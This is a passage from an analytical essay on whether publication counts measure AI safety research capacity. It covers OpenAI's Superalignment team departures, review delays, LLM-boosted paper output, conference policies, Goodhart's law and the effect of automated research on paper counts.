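| July 2024 | Prover-verifier preprint |
| 21–27 July 2024 | Weak-to-strong paper at ICML |
| 24–25 April 2025 | Sparse autoencoder paper at ICLR |

Based on these three papers, a count of conference papers would show none while the team existed and two after it ended. The second appeared at ICLR about 11 months after the team ended, and in that version Gao and colleagues still credit the project to the Superalignment Interpretability team. Counting by preprint date is somewhat better, showing one paper while the team existed and two afterwards.

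Crediting OpenAI is correct because the authors did the work there, but the 2025 paper does not show that OpenAI still had the team. On the day the sparse autoencoder preprint appeared, Willison (2024) noted that two of its nine authors had left within the past month. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named ten people who had left by late August, including five of the 12 authors on the weak-to-strong paper, which ICML had published in July. A sixth author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had reportedly been fired, so half of the paper's authors had left OpenAI by the end of August.

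It is harder to say how much capacity OpenAI lost. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April 2024, told Goldman that only about 16 of some 30 people working on long-term safety remained. This is a single estimate from a former employee who was critical of the company. He also said that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar work, so the loss was probably smaller than the end of the team suggests.

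Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on attempts to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. If he was right, both the number of researchers at OpenAI and the share of their work that reached the public were falling in 2024. Either could have caused a later drop in papers.

The papers also did not reveal that the team was short of computing power. According to Kahn's anonymous sources, the team never received the promised 20%, and its frequent requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets were turned down. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The weak-to-strong preprint came out during this period, and a reader would have taken it as a sign that the team was well equipped.

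Some reorganisations do not affect publication counts at all. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had disbanded another team, which it had created in 2024 to promote its mission, and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. Promoting a mission produces few conference papers, so a count would probably have missed both the team's creation and its end.

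### Delay in growing and shrinking groups

The weak-to-strong paper took about seven months to get from preprint to conference, and the sparse autoencoder paper took about ten and a half. Rejections lengthen this delay. If a paper has a one-in-four chance of acceptance at each submission, and a suitable deadline comes every four months, it will be rejected three times on average before it is accepted, which adds a year. In practice, authors improve their papers between attempts and give up on some of them, so the typical delay is probably shorter.

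A delay would do little harm if every group stayed the same size. If a group's staff changes by a factor g each year and its papers appear L years late, the count reflects a staff of

g^(−L) × current staff

With a delay of ten and a half months (L = 0.875), a group that doubles every year gets credit for about 55% of its present staff, and a group that halves every year gets credit for about 183%. If both have 20 researchers today, the shrinking group will appear more than three times as large as the growing one. The formula leaves out the time it takes to do the research, which adds to the delay and makes the distortion worse.

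A conference count is likely to underrate new safety institutes in particular, because they are often growing fast and conference papers appear some time after the research is done. Counting preprints removes most of this delay but includes work that has not been peer reviewed.

### Language models and the number of papers

Writing takes much less effort than it did before 2022, which can raise an institution's publication count even if no one joins it. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied about 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, taken from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

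The researchers first had to guess who was using a language model. They took abstracts from before 2023, asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite them, and compared how often each word occurred in the two versions. They then used an algorithm to search later abstracts for the same pattern, and counted an author as an adopter from the first paper that showed it. Finally, they compared how many papers adopters submitted before and after that point with the number submitted by similar authors who showed no sign of adoption.

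Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN relative to the comparison group. In the earlier model, this means that r rose by more than a third while C stayed the same.

The gains were uneven, so they could change how institutions rank. On arXiv, the increase was 43.0% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. If two such groups had published equally before and everyone in both adopted language models, the first group would now publish about 16% more than the second. Part of that gain corrects an old unfairness, because researchers who write in a second language used to spend more time on each paper, so their earlier counts understated what they could do.

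These percentages don't transfer directly to AI safety. Kusumegi and colleagues left out the core AI fields because research on AI was growing quickly for other reasons. They also say they have not shown cause and effect. Their method can detect adoption only when someone submits a paper, so authors are more likely to be classed as adopters just as they enter a productive period. It uses only abstracts and probably misses people who heavily edit the model's text. The data end before more capable reasoning models arrived, so the effect today could be much larger.

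The study also found that good writing had become a less reliable sign of good research. It measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a proxy for quality. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers that showed no sign of language model use, but a lower chance among assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal.

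Kusumegi and colleagues suspect that editors and reviewers who can no longer judge a paper by its writing may rely more on the authors' reputation and institution. This would make publication counts circular evidence, because a famous university would get more papers accepted due to its fame, and people would then cite its paper count as evidence that the fame was deserved. The big AI conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, which limits this effect, although a reviewer who has seen the preprint may know who wrote it.

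### How the conferences have responded

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting (ICLR, 2026). Authors withdrew 5,042, and 13,763 received a decision, based on 76,139 reviews. The 5,356 accepted papers were 27% of all submissions but 39% of those that received a decision. Anyone who defends a ranking by citing a conference's low acceptance rate should therefore say which of these rates they mean.

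The number of papers is growing faster than the number of reviewers. At ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for language technology conferences, submissions rose from 10,518 in the January 2026 cycle to 17,087 in May, while the number of reviewers rose from 8,633 to 10,636. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) says that the organisers therefore had to assign more reviewing to authors. Some of the rise may be seasonal, because researchers aim for particular conferences.

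The organisers have tried several remedies. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) introduced a trial in which area chairs write an assessment before authors reply to their reviews. ICML adopted a self-ranking policy, which Su and Su's *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* justifies by the slow growth in the number of good reviewers.

Other measures remove papers altogether. NeurIPS used detection software to enforce its policy on AI use in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view. It rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review and asked for evidence of substantial human contribution for another 123. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 of their authors had broken the rules on language models while reviewing other people's work.

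Each rule changes the share of an institution's studies that is counted. If a university's publication count fell between 2025 and 2026, someone would need to check whether it had done less research or a few of its members had broken a new rule.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This can happen to publication counts because an institution can publish more without becoming better at research. IBM's shift from papers to patents after 1989 suggests that rewards can change what researchers produce, although the company was also changing its research goals.

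The simplest way to raise a paper count is to divide the same work into more papers. ICML's program chairs call the results "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many submissions with small variations on one theme. Agarwal and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, say that generative AI has made the problem worse. If a group turns one study into four papers and three are accepted, the study adds three to the group's count instead of one. ICML generally requires people with four or more submissions to review, which makes slicing a little more work.

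Relabelling could also inflate counts of safety papers. The three-conference classification relies on titles and abstracts, so a group could get an ordinary robustness paper counted as safety by adding a few sentences about misaligned models to the abstract. As safety attracts more money and attention, more authors have a reason to do this. Some of the growth in safety papers may be relabelling, but nobody has measured how common it is.

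A funder could weaken these incentives by asking each group for its three best papers and reading them, in line with the Computing Research Association's advice to emphasise a small number of contributions. Splitting work into more papers would then hurt the group, because each paper would contain less. But the funder would no longer be counting publications, and reading the papers takes experts' time.

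### Automated research

When language models only help with writing, people still do the research behind each paper. If AI systems did the research too, the number of papers could become mostly unrelated to the number of staff. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned for something like this, with the stated goal of building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher that the company could then scale up with "vast amounts of compute".

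The evidence so far on whether AI agents can do research is mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished NeurIPS work in two case studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Anthropic's August 2026 study reported more success, finding that automated alignment researchers had mitigated ten target failures. Two case studies are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and mitigating failures that someone has already defined is easier than deciding what to study.

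In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a single unreleased model. That is about 11 times the 64 papers on generative AI that Strauss and colleagues had credited to the company over more than five years. The manuscripts are not conference papers, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal, computer-checkable proof could contain errors. But if even a tenth of them became accepted papers, OpenAI's paper count would be almost no guide to how many mathematicians it employs.

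Safety research is harder to automate in this way because a computer can check a formal proof, while someone usually has to judge whether an experiment on a model supports its conclusion. Let E be the number of agent-run studies an institution's computing power allows each year, H its number of researchers, and v the researcher-years that people need to check one study. The number of studies it can complete and check is then at most

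min(E, H / v)

Suppose an institute and a company each have ten safety researchers, and checking a study takes a twentieth of a researcher-year, so each group could check 200 studies a year. If the institute has enough computing power to run 30 studies a year and the company has enough to run 1,000, the institute will complete 30, limited by computing power, and the company will complete 200, limited by staff. If checking became ten times faster, the institute would still complete 30, but the company would complete all 1,000.

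These numbers are invented, and no institution has published the real ones for safety research, but the direction of change is easier to infer. As agents get better at research that people can check quickly, an institution's capacity will depend more on computing power and less on headcount. Access to models would give developers two advantages. A developer can study the inside of its newest model, and it can use that model as a researcher before anyone else can. OpenAI's mathematics release is already an example of the second advantage, since no university could have run the model that wrote the manuscripts.
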